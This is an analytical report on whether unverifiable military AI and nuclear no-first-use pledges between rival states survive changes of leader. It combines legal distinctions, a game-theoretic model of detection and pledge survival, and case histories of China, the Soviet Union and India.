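# Do Unverifiable Military AI Pledges Between Rival States Survive Changes of Leadership?

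## What is an unverifiable pledge, and what counts as its survival?

In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden had two months left in office. Neither government could check whether the other was keeping the promise, and American law did not oblige Biden's successor, Donald Trump, to keep it.

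An unverifiable pledge is a government's promise to hold back from something when its rival has no right to inspect and no court will punish a breach. Rival states often make such pledges. China has declared since 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and both Washington and Moscow have at times stopped nuclear testing without waiting for a treaty. A newer group, human-control pledges, covers military uses of artificial intelligence and promises that a human will make certain military decisions or be able to stop them. The value of these pledges depends partly on whether they outlast the leaders who make them, because weapons stay in service far longer than presidents stay in office.

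Political scientists treat such promises as a form of arms control. The usual definition, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote in 1961, covers any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count includes only written agreements with explicit rules, which would exclude many of the promises relevant to this report.

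### The terms

A government's declaratory policy is what it says in public about how it will use its forces. A declaratory pledge is one promise within that policy, with no inspection or enforcement. The best-known kind is no-first-use, the promise never to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict. A unilateral moratorium is a pause that one state declares on its own, often hoping that others will follow.

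Promises between states come in several legal forms, and American law distinguishes them more sharply than most. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for the US Congress, describes three. A treaty binds the country after two-thirds of the Senate consents and the president ratifies it. (International lawyers use "treaty" for any binding agreement.) An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president concludes it without that Senate vote. A non-binding instrument, or political commitment, creates no legal obligation, though breaking one may still have political consequences for a government. A president can both make and abandon a political commitment alone.

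Drafters signal whether a text is binding through their choice of verbs. The United States told the UN's International Law Commission in a submission that it uses "shall" and "agree" only in binding texts. A document's title does not settle whether it is binding. That depends on the intent its language reflects, according to the State Department paper *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*. In Lima the two leaders "affirmed the need", which is a rather weak promise. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke more loosely and told reporters that they had agreed, according to the transcript in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

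Non-binding texts used to leave almost no trace in Washington's official records. Since a 2022 change in the law, the Secretary of State must send Congress those likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists among the reported texts a multilateral "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy". It also notes that the law exempts instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and does not clearly require officials to write down an oral commitment. In November 2026, for example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that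 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a promise exists only in an official's recollection of a meeting, a later government has no text to repeat, amend or cancel.

Verification means agreed procedures for checking that a promise is kept, such as inspections or exchanges of data. Visibility is how easily the other side could detect a breach without such procedures, through satellites, spies or intercepted messages. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model both in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, a rival detects covert arming by its own means with probability τc if the arming state is closed to monitoring, and with a higher probability τo if the state has opened itself to monitoring. Visibility is τc, and verification is whatever raises τc to τo. If satellites alone would catch a new missile base nine times in ten, inspectors would add little. For a promise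 about who approves a launch, τc may be close to zero, because a launch order from an officer and one from a program could look the same from outside. States still hesitate to let inspectors in, because inspectors looking for one forbidden thing also learn how to attack the base.

A pledge is unverifiable when compliance is hard to observe and the parties have no agreed way to check it. Verifiability is a matter of degree, and it can change if someone invents a better way to check.

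An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have argued over that wording for more than a decade. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Most other states, including Britain and Switzerland, think adding "identify" could narrow the definition too much. The wording matters because a government can keep promising never to field autonomous weapons while shrinking the list of weapons it counts as autonomous.

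A decision-support system is software that recommends targets, plans or warnings to a human who formally decides. An officer who approves two hundred of its recommendations in an hour complies with the wording of most human-control pledges, but arguably not with their purpose.

### Binding, verifiable and reciprocal

A pledge can be legally binding, verifiable and mutual in any combination, although people often think of a "real" agreement as having all three properties.

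| Example | Legally binding | Agreed checks | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, the US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear forces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on building capital ships between the world wars | Yes | No, but highly visible | Yes |
| The 2015 Iran nuclear deal | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Lima statement on nuclear use | No | No | Yes |
| China's no-first-use declaration | No | No | No |

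Coe and Vaynman argue that the warship limits were the most successful arms control of the interwar years because spies could reliably verify them. Warships were so visible that nobody had to admit inspectors. Inspectors did have access under the Iran deal, but Trump could take the United States out in 2018 by his own decision because the deal was a political commitment. Even legal force and inspections together do not guarantee permanence. New START had both, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts.

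A pledge can look more reciprocal than it is. Dawn reported that in Lima the two governments published separate summaries, and that the Chinese one echoed the American point. Matching statements are easier to arrange than a joint text, and either government can later drop its own without changing the other's.

The table omits legally binding unilateral pledges because they are rare. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements had legally committed it to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but governments seldom intend to bind themselves legally when they make a declaratory pledge.

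### Three tests and four outcomes

"Does the pledge still stand?" has three different answers, depending on where one looks.

A pledge survives in words if the current government still states it, or confirms it when asked. It survives in machinery if the meetings, hotlines and offices that came with it still function. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which would count as machinery once officials staff and answer it. A pledge survives in conduct if the armed forces still act consistently with it. Some pledges, such as no-first-use declarations, never had any machinery, so only their words and the conduct behind them can be tested.

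A new leader can do four things with an inherited pledge. The leader may keep it by restating it and leaving its meetings and the armed forces' rules in place. The leader may let it lapse by neither withdrawing nor repeating it, so that after a few years even officials disagree about whether it applies. The leader may rewrite it by replacing the text or reinterpreting its key terms. Or the leader may openly revoke it.

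None of these describes a government that keeps repeating a pledge while secretly breaking it. The pledge then survives only in words, and the other side may not learn this for decades, if ever.

An invented case shows how the tests can give conflicting results. The leaders of two neighbours, Arland and Bostria, declare in the same week that no air-defence battery on their border will fire at a crewed aircraft until an officer has approved the shot. Their air-force staffs are to meet every spring to discuss close calls. Two years later Arland elects a new president. Asked about the pledge, her spokesman repeats it word for word. The spring meeting is postponed to autumn and then stops happening, because the colonel who organised it has retired and nobody took over the job. Meanwhile the batteries get new software that recommends a shot and fires after four seconds unless an officer cancels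 it.

The pledge's wording is unchanged, but the machinery for carrying it out no longer operates. Whether Arland still complies in practice is a legal question, because it can argue that an officer who does not cancel has approved. That reading would change the pledge's meaning without changing its wording. Bostria's satellites can photograph the batteries but not the four-second timer, so its analysts record the pledge as kept.

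Suppose instead that the new president calls the pledge a gift to Bostria and cancels it at a rally. Her air force distrusts the software and keeps its old firing rules, and the two staffs keep meeting because neither wants to shoot down an airliner. A pilot near the border is as safe as before, even though the pledge has been revoked. In both cases, someone who followed only the speeches would misjudge what had changed.

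A pledge's survival doesn't show that it was wise. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper critical of arms control, argues that Washington typically keeps honouring the substance and "spirit" of agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, a pledge that lasts on the American side could put the United States at a disadvantage. Each side's conduct also needs checking separately, because one state may be keeping a pledge that the other has abandoned.

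### What counts as a change of leader

A leadership change is the replacement of the head of government or ruling leader, with or without a change of party. A new defence minister does not count, and neither does a second term.

In a country with regular elections, rivals know in advance when the leadership might change. Xi could tell Biden in Lima that China was ready to work with the next administration, as NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported, because everybody knew when it would take office and who would lead it. A new American president also brings in new appointees, so the officials who negotiated a pledge tend to leave along with the leader who made it. Where no election can remove the ruler, the change comes through death, retirement or a struggle inside the ruling party, and outsiders cannot know the date in advance. The party and most of its officials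 usually stay, which might favour continuity, but a successor from the same party can also change course abruptly, as Mikhail Gorbachev did after 1985.

Formal titles do not always show who holds power. Dmitry Medvedev was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012, but Vladimir Putin remained the dominant figure as prime minister, so it would be a stretch to say that a promise from those years had passed to a new ruler.

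No military AI pledge has yet been through a change of leader in China or Russia. In 2019 a UN expert group whose members include China, Russia and the United States endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Xi and Putin were in power then and still are, while the United States has changed president twice since, in January 2021 and January 2025. Xi discussed human involvement with Biden in 2024 and with Trump in Shenzhen in 2026, but his consistency is not evidence of what his successor would do.

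A change of leader does not always threaten restraint. Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes its intentions harder to read, and that this uncertainty can push adversaries to write agreements they would otherwise have thought unnecessary or hopeless. On this view, a transition can end one pledge and lead to another.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Only a few unverifiable pledges between major rivals have been through a change of leader, so a survival rate calculated from them would mean very little. With seven cases, reclassifying one changes the rate by fourteen percentage points.

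The best-known cases are also a skewed sample. People remember pledges that lasted for decades or collapsed in scandal, but those that lapsed quietly left no announcement or date, so any list drawn from history books probably undercounts them. Much of the record is American and Soviet. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, looking at a broader set of countries changes the lessons: arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, and observers often misjudge how violations affect an agreement.

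Because some conduct is secret, a state can cheat unseen or look guilty when it is not. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that Washington would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Outsiders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and that misreading contributed to the war of 2003. Since even inspectors on the ground could not settle the matter, judgements about conduct based on press reports and satellite pictures should have a wide margin of error.

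A clear change of policy after a change of leader may have little to do with the new leader. The United States voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against the next one in 2025, after Trump returned to office. Bruun and colleagues think the new administration is probably part of the explanation, along with geopolitical tension and the resolution's text. But Israel also moved from abstaining to voting against between the two votes, under the same prime minister.

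Pledges also differ in how much they constrain the leaders who inherit them. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, though none has formally renounced the idea. A successor who does not want such a system will honour the pledge without effort, so its survival is weak evidence that another pledge would last if it blocked something the armed forces wanted.

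## Why would a new leader keep a promise that nobody can check?

A government would gain today if its rival believed its promise about the future, but both know that breaking the promise may later serve the government's interests better than keeping it. Economists call this a commitment problem. People who sell houses get around it by signing a contract that a court can enforce. Rival states have no such court, and a change of leader makes the problem worse because the person who made the promise will not be the one who has to keep it.

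New leaders sometimes keep promises that no court would enforce. In February 2020 the Trump administration made a non-binding agreement with the Taliban to withdraw American forces from Afghanistan by May 2021. Biden inherited the deal, moved the deadline to August and pulled the troops out. As Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) recount in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Biden argued that the Taliban would probably have attacked American troops if the United States had missed the deadline. But the Taliban could see whether the troops had left and could retaliate at once. A leader who inherits a promise about the software in a command post has much less to fear from breaking it, because the rival can't check whether it has been kept.

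### A model of an inherited promise

A small model shows how much detection it takes for a new leader to keep an inherited promise. It is a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Here the parties are rival states, and each round lasts for one leader's time in office. A state gets R if both hold back, P if neither does, and T if it cheats while the other holds back, where T > R > P. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a leader gives to the next round compared with this one.

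The pledge survives to the next round with probability s. Otherwise it lapses, and both sides get P from then on. If a state cheats, its rival finds out with probability d, and restraint then ends for good. If the rival doesn't find out, the game goes on as before.

Let G be the value of having a live pledge instead of none. A live pledge is worth R − P in the current round. With probability s it is still alive in the next round, and that prospect counts at the discounted weight δ. So:

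G = (R − P) + δs·G, which gives G = (R − P)/(1 − δs).

A leader who cheats gains T − R at once and, with probability d, loses the future of the pledge, which is worth δs·G. Restraint therefore holds if:

T − R ≤ d·δs·(R − P)/(1 − δs).

Suppose that cheating brings a gain of 1, that mutual restraint is worth 2 more than an open race, and that δ is 0.9.

| Chance that the pledge passes on (s) | What a leader loses if caught (δs·G) | Detection chance needed (d) |
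|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | about 6% |
| 75% | 4.2 | about 24% |
| 50% | 1.6 | about 61% |
| 37% | 1 | 100% |

If everybody expects the pledge to last, a leader will keep it even with a 94% chance of getting away with a breach. If the pledge has only an even chance of passing to the next leader, the current one will keep it only if the rival catches more than half of all breaches. If the chance of it passing on is below about 37%, even perfect inspection would not be enough. A change of leader can therefore damage a pledge before the new leader takes over, because the current one has less to lose by cheating if the successor will probably drop the promise anyway.

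Either side can let a pledge lapse, so its chance of survival, s, depends on both. If each government has an 87% chance of carrying it over, the chance that both do is only about 75%.

If every breach is detected and every new leader inherits the pledge, the condition reduces to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This is the textbook result for a "grim trigger", the strategy of cooperating until the first breach and never again. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) uses it as a baseline. If the pledge may lapse, δs replaces δ, so a patient leader who doubts that the pledge will last behaves like an impatient one.

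When T equals R, a leader gains nothing by cheating, so the left side is zero and the condition holds without any detection. But the pledge then constrains nothing. If the rival's restraint is worth nothing to a state (R = P), the state loses nothing by getting caught, and no amount of detection will make it keep the promise.

### What the model leaves out

In the model nobody is ever wrongly accused. Suppose instead that honest conduct sets off a false alarm with probability f in each round, and that restraint ends then too. The condition becomes:

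T − R ≤ (d − f)·δs·(R − P)/(1 − δs(1 − f)).

Detection deters cheating only to the extent that it is more likely than a false alarm. With s at 75% and false alarms in one round out of ten, the chance of detection needed rises from 24% to about 39%. McGillivray and Smith note that many scholars think the grim trigger is unsuitable for describing states because it requires perfect information.

A constant s also leaves out the electoral calendar. In a version with one-year rounds, the leader changes every fourth year and the pledge has an even chance of surviving each change. If the other numbers stay the same and everyone expects compliance in the remaining years, the detection chance needed is about 12% in the first year of a term and 22% in the last, when cheating is most tempting.

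The model's least realistic feature is probably that it gives every leader the same payoffs. A new president may badly want a weapon that the last one disliked, which would suddenly raise T − R. The model also leaves out the state that gets cheated, which receives the worst payoff. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying may start work on the banned system purely as insurance, but to the rival this looks the same as cheating.

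### Why governments choose promises they can drop

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argued that governments often choose fragile promises because of the fragility. Informal agreements let a government avoid a conspicuous national pledge, skip the political fight over ratification, move quickly and quietly, and change or renounce the deal later. Treaties stake a country's reputation more openly, which makes their promises more credible but the treaties more awkward to leave. Informal agreements can also cover major issues, and Lipson points out that one settled the Cuban missile crisis.

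The American record supports much of this. Bradley and colleagues built two databases with more than three thousand non-binding US agreements, partly by filing freedom-of-information requests to over twenty agencies, and interviewed the officials who make them. The main attraction was flexibility. A president can make a non-binding agreement on almost any topic without asking Congress, and leaving one usually damages reputation less than leaving a binding one. Partners often prefer non-binding agreements too, since their own agencies may have no power to sign binding ones. An official in the Justice Department's antitrust division called such agreements "trust-building exercises" and said the division tended to use them with China, India and Russia.

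Flexible promises are less credible, and foreign leaders know it. When George W. Bush offered Vladimir Putin a non-binding deal on cutting weapons, Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure that the United States was firmly committed. A rival can also learn much more about how many American politicians support a promise from a Senate vote than from a president's word.

Bradley and colleagues list self-interest, reciprocity, reputation and informal sanctions as reasons to comply with informal agreements. They note that binding agreements often depend on the same things, because international courts seldom enforce them either. They also cite the international lawyer Richard Baxter's older observation that "bureaucratic habit" leads officials to do what they have said they will do. This habit doesn't depend on anyone detecting violations, and among career officials it can last through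 a change of president.

Sceptics call such promises cheap talk, a game theory term for messages that nobody can check and that senders lose nothing by sending. The model seems to support the sceptics, because its condition does not include the promise. Two states could hold back without a promise if they met the condition, and would cheat despite one if they did not.

But the repeated game has more than one stable outcome. If each side expects the other to cheat, both will, even where restraint would have been stable. A public statement can shift those expectations and settle what would count as a breach, but only if its wording is clear. Lipson cites the Basic Principles Agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972, which was so vague that the political scientist Alexander George called it "a pseudoagreement". It seemed to show that Washington accepted Soviet ideas about peaceful coexistence,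 when it did not.

To settle the argument, we would need a case in which a new leader wanted something the pledge banned, could have obtained it undetected, and still held back. Such cases will be rare because governments tend to promise what they already intend to do. Ronald Reagan comes fairly close to meeting the first condition. He attacked Jimmy Carter's unratified SALT II limits on nuclear forces as legitimising an arms race, yet said in the same month of 1982 that the United States would not undercut them. But his policy always depended on Soviet reciprocity, and both sides were monitoring each other's missiles.

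### Does the blame fall on the leader or the country?

In the model, a detected breach ends restraint for good, whoever is in power. McGillivray and Smith think that governments often punish the leader rather than the country. They cite the Gulf states, which cut economic ties with Jordan after the 1991 war because King Hussein had not enforced sanctions on Iraq. Soon after Hussein died in 1999, they offered Jordan money and trade, although his son Abdullah had changed little of substance.

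In one version of the game, each state refuses to cooperate with a foreign leader who has cheated but is willing to cooperate with that leader's successor. Voters then have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, even if they liked the breach, because doing so restores cooperation. This gives leaders who want to stay in office a reason not to cheat. With payoffs of T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, the ordinary grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least one half, while leader-specific punishment needs only about 0.09 if holding office is worth 10.

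That result requires both leaders to be easy to remove. If either is hard to remove, the condition is the same as for the ordinary grim trigger, so the mechanism offers little for a pledge between Washington and Beijing. The mechanism also requires voters to see what their leader did, and the public is even less likely than a rival's spies to learn of a secret breach of an AI pledge. A new leader can still make a fresh start and revive a restraint that the previous one ruined, but may also feel less need to protect a reputation that will pass to someone else.

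Renshon, Dafoe and Huth's *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* reports two survey experiments on how much of a reputation passes to the next leader. In the first, 1,804 people recruited online read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers varied at random whether Country A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether the same leader had been in charge then, and how much control that leader had over foreign policy. Participants then estimated whether Country A would back down this time.

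In one experiment, a country's record of standing firm raised the estimated chance that it would stand firm again from 35% to 80%. Where leaders had complete control over foreign policy, the effect was about 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and 28 points if a new one had taken over, so more than half of it remained after the leader changed. The part of the effect tied to the individual leader was 24 points for powerful leaders and 16 points for those with very little influence. In a second experiment, which used a detailed scenario of a confrontation between the United States and Iran, the overall effect of past behaviour was 34 points. The part tied to the individual leader was 11 points for influential leaders and 5 points for weak ones.

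These participants were Americans paid to answer a questionnaire, not intelligence analysts, and the experiments concerned resolve in a crisis. A country known for never backing down isn't necessarily known for keeping its word. Still, the results fit the wider field. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports that scholars increasingly agree that both states and leaders have reputations, and adds that leaders can also earn an international reputation for resolve through what they do at home. A new president may therefore take office with a record that foreign governments have already studied.

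For pledges, the split matters most where power is concentrated. If observers treat an autocrat's promise as personal, they should discount it heavily when the autocrat leaves power, and s falls even if the successor means to keep the promise.

### What the statistics show about turnover

Because there are so few pledges between rivals to count, the large statistical studies look at related kinds of commitment. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) examined bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They tested whether governments were more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end after a new leader with different domestic backers took office. Non-democracies were more likely to do so, but in democracies such a change made no difference.

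*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the test to alliances, economic sanctions, trade and votes in the UN General Assembly. The data cover countries of more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. New leaders with new backers changed foreign policy more in all four areas, although for sanctions the pattern appeared only when the United States was excluded, because its use of sanctions has been so steady. Democracies were at least as consistent as other states, and often more so. In trade, however, both kinds of government changed policy. This fits poorly with *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith 2004), which found that new leaders disrupted trade in autocracies but had little effect in democracies.

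UN votes are the closest of the four to a political commitment, since the executive decides them and they don't bind anyone. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll 2015) had already used them to measure changes in foreign policy. But governments vote in public, so the votes resemble the words of a pledge more than the conduct it promises.

In the 2023 interview *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes gives two reasons why foreign policy stays steady in democracies. A democratic leader needs a large coalition, so successive leaders probably share some supporters. Legislatures, courts and officials can also block or slow a change. Congress stopped Trump from lifting sanctions on Russia in his first term, and its votes in support of NATO helped keep the United States in the alliance.

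The second reason is weak for the pledges at issue here. When a president makes a political commitment alone, Congress has nothing to defend. Mattes lists the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement among those Trump abandoned in that term. Obama had kept the Iran deal and the Paris emissions pledge non-binding to avoid seeking congressional approval. Mattes also lists the Open Skies agreement, a ratified treaty, so legal form does not explain everything. Mattes worries too that polarisation is eroding the first reason. If voters reward a president for undoing whatever the other party did, shared supporters will no longer hold policy steady.

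The same research suggests that in an autocracy, a successor who relies on the same officials and generals has less reason to change course than one who wins by displacing them. *A certain gamble* (2023), a study of how rivalries end, goes further, arguing that only a change in a rival's governing institutions should end a rivalry and that a more conciliatory leader is not enough. If that is right, the reasons for a pledge between rivals, and the reasons to break it, usually outlast both of the leaders who made it.

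Turnover can also keep a pledge from becoming a treaty. Böhmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, argues that ratification becomes less likely when a leader with different domestic supporters replaces one who favoured the treaty. A government that plans to start with a political commitment and add a treaty later may therefore miss its chance to get the treaty ratified.

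American executive orders, a president's written instructions to the government, are a useful domestic comparison. Like political commitments, they take one signature to make and one to cancel. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) applied survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study time until death, to orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. How long an order lasted depended partly on its own features and partly on the later political climate.

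About three-quarters of the nearly 6,500 executive orders that U.S. presidents issued between 1937 and January 2021 were never revoked. An order had roughly an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and that chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Presidents revoked 21% of the orders that moved property, people or money, which were harder to undo, compared with 30% of the rest.

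These figures are not evidence that successors honour the orders, because many orders stay on the books after people have stopped using them. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, and the White House described them as obsolete or inactive. Some had remained in force only on paper for decades.

*Persistent Unilateral Action* offers a formal explanation of why some unilateral policies last. A sympathetic president acts alone on behalf of a weak interest group, the policy reduces opposition, and a later president finds it less worthwhile to reverse. It is hard to name such a group for a promise about who authorises a nuclear launch. Contractors and military commands are more likely to organise in support of the weapon than in support of a promise to restrict its use.

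### Six conditions to test

Theory and evidence together suggest that an unverifiable pledge should be more likely to survive a new leader under six conditions, each corresponding to a quantity in the model.

| Condition | Why it should help | What to look for in a case |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost to the holder | Shrinks T − R, the gain from cheating | Whether the armed forces wanted what the pledge ruled out |
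| Visibility | Raises d | Whether satellites, spies or accidents would expose a breach |
| Reciprocity | Raises R − P, the loss if restraint ends | Whether the rival could answer by dropping a restraint of its own |
| Standing machinery | Raises s through habit, and may raise d | Regular meetings, a hotline, staff whose job includes the pledge |
| Domestic anchor | Raises s, because leaving takes more than one decision | A law, a budget line or an office that owns the pledge |
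| No strong tie to one leader or party | Raises s, because cancelling it wins few votes | Whether the successor campaigned against it |

The conditions overlap, so a case with several of them cannot show which one made the pledge last. Regular meetings, for instance, tend to continue because both sides benefit from them, which is a form of reciprocity. The hardest condition to separate from the rest is that the pledge requires little sacrifice, because such a pledge can last without any of the other five. The informative cases are therefore those in which restraint required a significant sacrifice.

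Domestic backing is the condition for a pledge's survival that leaders most often give up on purpose. Governments choose informal promises largely to avoid the legislature, and a president who bypasses Congress to get a pledge quickly also removes one of the few things that could make the pledge awkward for the next president to drop.

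## Which no-first-use pledges outlasted their authors, and did rivals believe them?

China's no-first-use pledge is 62 years old, and no inspector has ever checked it. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances" (The Japan Times, 2024). On 16 October 2026, its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the policy had not changed and would not change (Xinhua, *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策*, 2026).

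The Soviet Union pledged no first use in 1982, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. India has kept a qualified version through two changes of governing party. American presidents have always refused to make one. Documents can show whether a government still states its pledge, but it is harder to trace whether rivals believe it, because the evidence is in their war plans. Rivals have mostly planned as if these pledges did not exist.

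### China, from Mao to Xi

Mao Zedong's government made the pledge, and Hua Guofeng, Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping inherited it. The Communist Party ruled throughout, but not every succession was smooth. Hua had Mao's widow arrested and then lost power to Deng. The government published white papers on arms control under Jiang in 1995, Hu in 2005 and Xi in 2025, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*. The Jamestown Foundation counts no-first-use among the principles that lasted through those thirty years.

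China's no-first-use pledge looked most in doubt just after the most recent change of leader. Xi took over the party in November 2012, and his December speech to the missile force did not mention no-first-use. A defence white paper in April 2013 left it out too. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a study for a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the alarm that followed. The American analyst James Acton pointed out that the official wording had also changed from China "is adhering" to the policy to China "has adhered" to it. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, replied that the white paper simply had a different format from earlier ones.

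China put the pledge back in its 2019 and 2025 papers. Cheng infers that Chinese officials now know how closely Americans read these texts, so another omission would probably be deliberate. The missing sentence might have attracted much less notice in the middle of Hu's term.

Who made the pledge helps explain why it has lasted. On the Sinica Podcast, Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that Mao, Deng and Zhou Enlai set a few nuclear principles decades ago and that China has never explained its doctrine much beyond them. Pan Zhenqiang, another retired general, argues that dropping the pledge would contradict the thinking of the country's founders. The pledge has probably lasted longer because it is tied to the founder of a party that still rules, although a close tie to one leader should normally shorten a pledge's life. Cheng cites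 a comparison of the 2017 and 2020 editions of a Chinese military textbook, which found more quotations from Xi and less emphasis on every earlier leader except Mao.

For most of the pledge's history, China also gave up very little by keeping it. With 200 warheads or fewer, China could not have disarmed either superpower by striking first, and trying would have risked its own destruction.

China has repeatedly tried to make its no-first-use pledge mutual. In January 1994 it sent a draft treaty to the four other nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (the United States, Russia, Britain and France). Russia agreed to a two-way version that year, and the two countries wrote it into a friendship treaty in 2001. In July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry proposed that all five powers sign a treaty or, failing that, issue a political statement (*No-first-use of Nuclear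 Weapons Initiative*, 2024). Pacific Forum (2025) rated the proposal's chances as very poor. Sun Xiaobo renewed the request at the NPT review conference in April 2026 (*Statement by Sun Xiaobo*, 2026).

In *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*, Ambassador Shen Jian said that if Washington doubts the credibility of a no-first-use pledge, the nuclear powers can negotiate a legally binding one. A treaty would make the pledge more awkward to renounce openly, but the Americans still wouldn't know what a Chinese leader would do while losing a war, which is their main worry.

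### The Soviet pledge and its end in 1993

Leonid Brezhnev made the Soviet pledge in June 1982 and died that November. Yuri Andropov, Konstantin Chernenko and Mikhail Gorbachev all kept it, and it outlasted the Soviet Union by almost two years. In November 1993 Boris Yeltsin's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, unveiled a military doctrine without it. Moscow could now fire nuclear weapons at any attacker, even a non-nuclear country allied to a nuclear one, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Drops No-First-Use Pledge on Its Nuclear Weapons*. Grachev exempted the 157 countries that had signed the NPT. Ukraine had not signed and still had Soviet warheads on its soil, so Russian observers took the wording as pressure on Kyiv.

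Moscow dropped the pledge after the change of regime, but it did so because the military balance had shifted. During the Cold War the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had the larger conventional forces in Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore promise not to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States, Britain and France kept that option for a war they might otherwise lose. By 1993 the positions had reversed, and a Soviet leader in Yeltsin's place might well have dropped the pledge too. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) observes that Russia's later wording in effect copied the Western position of the Cold War. That wording, which stayed almost the same from 2000 until the 2014 doctrine, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatens the existence of the state.

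Few in the West regretted the end of Brezhnev's no-first-use pledge. The Los Angeles Times editorial *New Hot Air After Old?* treated the new doctrine that dropped it as an admission that the promise had been "no more than hot air to begin with".

The East German army's files, which opened to researchers after German reunification in 1990, supported that judgement. They contained plans and exercises in which Warsaw Pact forces used nuclear weapons early in an attack on Western Europe. Some of the scenarios assumed that NATO was about to fire, so a Soviet planner could have called the strike pre-emption, but it would still have been first use. Nobody knows whether the Politburo would have ordered such a strike. Still, the pledge officially remained in place for years while the armed forces kept options that contradicted it.

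Zhao reports in APLN's *It's Time to Talk About No First Use* that some American strategists compare China's pledge with the Soviet policy of the 1980s, when planners secretly kept first-use options.

### India's qualified promise

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 under Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), who announced a no-first-use policy. In August 1999, an advisory board published a draft doctrine that promised to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. The official version, which the cabinet issued in January 2003, kept the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere. Vajpayee's own government had therefore weakened the pledge within five years.

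The Congress party, the BJP's rival, took office in 2004 and kept India's 2003 nuclear doctrine for ten years. Before the 2014 election, the BJP promised in its manifesto to "revise" and "update" the doctrine. It won under Narendra Modi, did not change the doctrine, and left the promise out of its 2019 manifesto, as The Diplomat (2019) reported. *India's 'No First Use' Nuclear Doctrine*, published by the Indian defence think tank IDSA, describes Modi's government as choosing the status quo in his first term despite frequent provocations from Pakistan.

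On 16 August 2019, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh visited the Pokhran test site on the anniversary of Vajpayee's death. Singh said that India had strictly adhered to the doctrine but that "what happens in future depends on the circumstances". Dalton (2019) wrote in *Much Ado About India's No-first-use Nuke Policy* that the minister appeared to have nullified the policy. The IDSA commentary replied that Singh had said nothing unusual and had confirmed no-first-use as India's policy.

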